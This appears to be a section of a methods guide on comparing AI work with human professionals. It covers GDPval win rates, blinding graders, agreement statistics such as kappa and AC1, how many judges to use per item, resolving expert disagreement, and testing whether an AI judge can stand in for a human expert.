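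In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with the human professional. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and in updated results for the benchmark the top model reached roughly 74%. Parity on this measure is above 50% because ties count in the AI's favour. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals will score 55%.

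Two graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. We can estimate how this affects a score by ignoring ties and assuming that one of the two results is always truly better. If each grader independently picks the better result with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that each is right 82% of the time. A model that does better work on 80% of tasks would then win only 69% of comparisons judged by one grader. Taking the majority of three graders would raise this to 75%. Noisy judging pulls a win rate towards 50%, much as noisy human scores did with the virology percentiles.

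Each comparison took over an hour, and grading one model requires 1,980 of them, nine on each of 220 tasks. OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time. Evaluators still run new models on the tasks, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did with GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Can graders tell which work is AI's?

Graders may still recognize who or what produced a piece of work after the author's name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

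Evaluators can check the blinding by asking graders, after each verdict, which result they think came from AI. If the blinding works, about half the guesses will be right. With 400 independent guesses, anything from 45% to 55% correct is compatible with chance. If graders recognised the AI's work in 30% of comparisons and guessed in the rest, they would be right about 65% of the time.

Graders may also use quality to guess which work is the AI's. If they expect AI to do worse, they will pick whichever result they liked less, and if the AI loses 60% of comparisons, they will be right 60% of the time without recognising AI work. Asking graders to explain each guess helps to distinguish recognition from guesses based on quality, as does asking a separate group to guess from short passages that reveal little about quality.

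When graders correctly guess that work came from AI, it matters only if the guess changes their grade. Evaluators can test this by showing the same work to two groups of graders, telling one group that AI made it and the other that a person did. If the AI label lowers the win rate by 8 points and graders recognise AI work 30% of the time, the bias in the main study is about 2.4 points.

Standardizing the format would hide many clues about whether a person or an AI did the work, but it can also remove part of what the graders should judge. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, which clients also care about. A common format would have removed little that graders needed from peer reviews, where the argument matters more than the layout.

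Judges should also work without seeing each other's verdicts, since otherwise they may agree because one copied the other. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two of four audiologists scored each simulated consultation without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted it, or how the other judge had scored it. Each judge also got a balanced mix of AI and human consultations.

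### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. If two judges each approve 93% of items at random, they will agree on 87% of them. Two common measures correct for this with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both equal 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa assumes that judges who answer at random would use each answer as often as they did in the study. For two judges who each approve 93% of items, chance agreement is then 0.93² + 0.07² = 87%. Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges guess little when nearly all answers are the same. With two possible answers, its estimate is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13%.

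In both of these invented cases, two judges assess 100 criticisms and disagree on 12, with each judge giving the only "yes" on six:

| Both "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 87 | 1 | 88% | 0.08 | 0.86 |

In the second row, the judges' agreement is very low by kappa but very high by AC1. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. AC1 is high because the judges nearly always give the same answer, and kappa is low because when one of them says "no", the other agrees only one time in seven.

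Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when a second scientist judged the 908 criticisms of 27 papers. They also had three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge these criticisms.

| Question | Two scientists: agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Two AI judges: AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
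| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most answers were "yes". But the few "no" answers determine which reviewer made more mistakes, and the scientists often disagreed about those. Both scientists called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they split on 129. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only 36% of the time. The published figures imply that this share was about 54% for AI-written criticisms and 20% for human ones, so the scientists agreed more often about the AI reviewers' mistakes.

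### Agreement without correctness

The AI judges agreed with each other about significance far more than the scientists agreed among themselves, but the AI judges' agreement with the scientists was only 0.43 to 0.55 (AC1). The models seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'. Their agreement is not evidence that this standard is better, because three judges who all give higher marks to longer answers, for example, will also agree closely while making the same error.

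One shared weakness may be ignorance of a field's norms, the most common complaint about the AI reviewers. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who judged this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. Models without this knowledge could unanimously call the criticism significant.

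Human agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since experts from the same field can make the same mistake as each other or as a faulty answer key. Agreement also depends heavily on the question, so judges can disagree without being careless. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts because they checked only facts, such as whether a calculated value was within a set tolerance. Evaluators can raise agreement by asking such questions, but a list of factual checks may not cover the overall quality of the work.

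### How many judges per item

An extra judge makes the verdict on an item more reliable, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to calculate the improvement. Its example uses artificial ratings, generated to teach the method, in which three raters each score 120 short texts by language learners from 0 to 5. The ratings therefore can't be used to estimate how reliable real judges are.

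The true differences between texts have a variance of 0.871. The residual disagreement, which remains after allowing for some judges being stricter overall, has a variance of 0.391. With *n* judges per text, the reliability of the average rating is

0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/*n*).

The share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between texts is 0.69 for one judge, 0.87 for three and 0.92 for five.

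That answers the question for someone who needs a trustworthy score for each text. Someone who wants only the average over all texts should spend the money differently. With a budget of 360 ratings, and leaving aside overall strictness for now, the options are:

| Texts | Judges per text | Reliability of one text's score | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
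| 120 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Adding judges per text improves the third column but worsens the fourth, because fewer texts can be graded. This tradeoff explains much of the conflicting advice in the literature.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators to rank translation systems. They repeatedly sampled smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study's ranking agreed with every significant difference between systems in the first. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They did not test more than two ratings per document.

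Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that up to 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile. Their simulations, based on real ratings of offensive comments, compare two models by how closely they match people's average rating of each comment. Noise in that average hides small differences between models. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of five is typically off by 0.45 points and an average of 100 by 0.10. More ratings per item helped when the measure was the average size of a model's error, but more items helped when it was the share of items on which one model came closer than the other to people's average rating.

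Both approaches can underestimate how much the choice of people matters. A strict judge is strict on every item, so adding items does not average this out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. Tracking the raters raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 when the measure was average error, but left it at 40 when the measure was accuracy against the most common answer. In a dataset of toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for average error and stayed at one for accuracy. These numbers are rough, because above ten the researchers tried only multiples of 20.

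| Study | Aim | Advice for a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Rank systems by average quality | More items, one rating each |
| Homan and colleagues | Match people's average rating closely | More ratings per item, up to 100 |
| Homan and colleagues | Count the items on which one model is closer | More items |
| Pandita and colleagues | Match people's average rating, tracking who gave it | More ratings per item than without tracking |

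When everyone rates every item, as in the safety dataset, adding people also means adding ratings per item. A split-plot design can add people while keeping the number of ratings per item the same. In Kishore's example, judges' overall strictness has a variance of 0.145. If the same three people rate all 120 texts, this variance raises the standard error of the average from 0.09 to 0.24. The standard error is only 0.09 if the same 360 ratings come from 36 people who each rate ten of the texts.

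A comparison of AI with people usually estimates an average gap, so most items need only one judge, who should grade both the AI and the human version. Riley and colleagues found that giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English-German rankings compared with assigning translations to raters freely. The study also needs many judges, because each may lean towards or against AI work. Some items need a second judge to measure disagreement. Kim and colleagues used a similar design, with 45 judges and a second opinion on a third of the papers.

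GDPval used more comparisons per task than this reasoning suggests. Under the simple assumptions above, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks give a standard error of about 2.3 points for a model that wins half the time. One comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points with a third fewer comparisons.

### When experts disagree

Evaluators who collect several verdicts on an item have to decide what to do with them:

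| Option | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Keep the most common answer | There is a right answer and errors are mostly independent |
| Adjudication | Another expert, or a discussion, settles the dispute | Someone can settle it by checking the evidence |
| Keeping the distribution | Record how many judges gave each answer | Experts reasonably differ |

Two disputes from the peer-review study show the difference. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known error in climate models, and the scientist judging this criticism pointed to the lines and the equation where the authors had made the correction. An adjudicator could settle such a dispute in minutes, and would preferably not know which judge or reviewer held which view. The other dispute was about whether a physics paper should publish more of its analysis. That depends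 on what the field expects, so an adjudicator would only add another opinion.

According to Pandita and colleagues, dataset creators commonly collect three to five answers per item and combine them into one before publishing. This hides how close the vote was. Suppose five experts vote 3 to 2 that a criticism is significant. If only the majority answer is kept, an AI that calls the criticism insignificant is marked wrong, even though two of the five experts agree with it.

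The majority vote also favors an AI that gives typical answers. In the 3-to-2 case, an AI that sides with the majority agrees with 60% of the experts, while only 40% of the expert pairs (four of ten) agree. The AI therefore seems more consistent with the experts than they are with each other, as may have happened with CheXNet. The fair comparison scores each expert against the other four and the AI against the same groups of four.

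Evaluators can avoid this choice by publishing every judge's answer. Kim and colleagues kept both scientists' verdicts in their main analysis. For a benchmark built from the same data, they listed the human criticisms that an AI reviewer should find, and included only those that both scientists had given full marks. This rule is stricter than a majority vote and leaves out criticisms that experts disagree about.

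### Can an AI replace one of the judges?

AI judges are cheap, so evaluators want to know when they can replace experts with them. An interchangeability test compares the rate of agreement between two experts with the rate between an expert and the AI. The AI is interchangeable with an expert for that task if replacing one expert with it lowers agreement by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

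Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of the test. The AI columns show each model's agreement with a scientist, averaged over the two scientists:

| Question | Two scientists | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 86.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 90.4% |

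No model scores more than 4 points below the scientists, and Claude Opus 4.7 matches them on all three questions. A proper test would also need a confidence interval for each difference, which the analyst could calculate by resampling whole papers. With only 27 papers, the intervals might be too wide to rule out a shortfall of 5 points.

A test based on percent agreement can also be far too easy. A judge that called every criticism correct without reading it would agree with a scientist 88.9% of the time, more often than a second scientist did. It would also score higher on AC1, at about 0.88 compared with 0.82 for the two scientists. Only on Cohen's kappa would it score lower, at 0 compared with 0.28. Evaluators should therefore report kappa as well, or show how often the AI rejects the items that experts reject. GPT-5.4 did better than this hypothetical judge, because it accepted only 13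 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. Ten of those 13 came from AI reviewers, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because the agreement figures imply that about 25 of the 36 did too.

An AI judge can agree well with human raters and still be biased. Kishore simulated an AI judge that favored longer texts. Its average rating met the usual standards for agreement with people, even though it rose by 0.23 points more than the human rating for each standard deviation of length. Evaluators can find such a bias by checking whether the gap between AI and human ratings depends on the work's length, its style or, most importantly here, whether an AI wrote it.

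On GDPval, agreement was 71% between two professionals and 66% between a professional and OpenAI's automated grader. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for a professional. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer AI judge on the same benchmark, and the judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%, which is too wide to show whether the judge agrees with experts as often as a second professional would.

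Passing the test justifies replacing only one human judge with an AI. Three AI judges that nearly always agree provide little more information than one. In Kishore's simulated data, asking the same AI judge five times raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two differently worded prompts gave 0.88. Even in that last figure, a preference the models share, such as one for longer texts, is counted as a real difference in quality, so some of the judges still have to be people.
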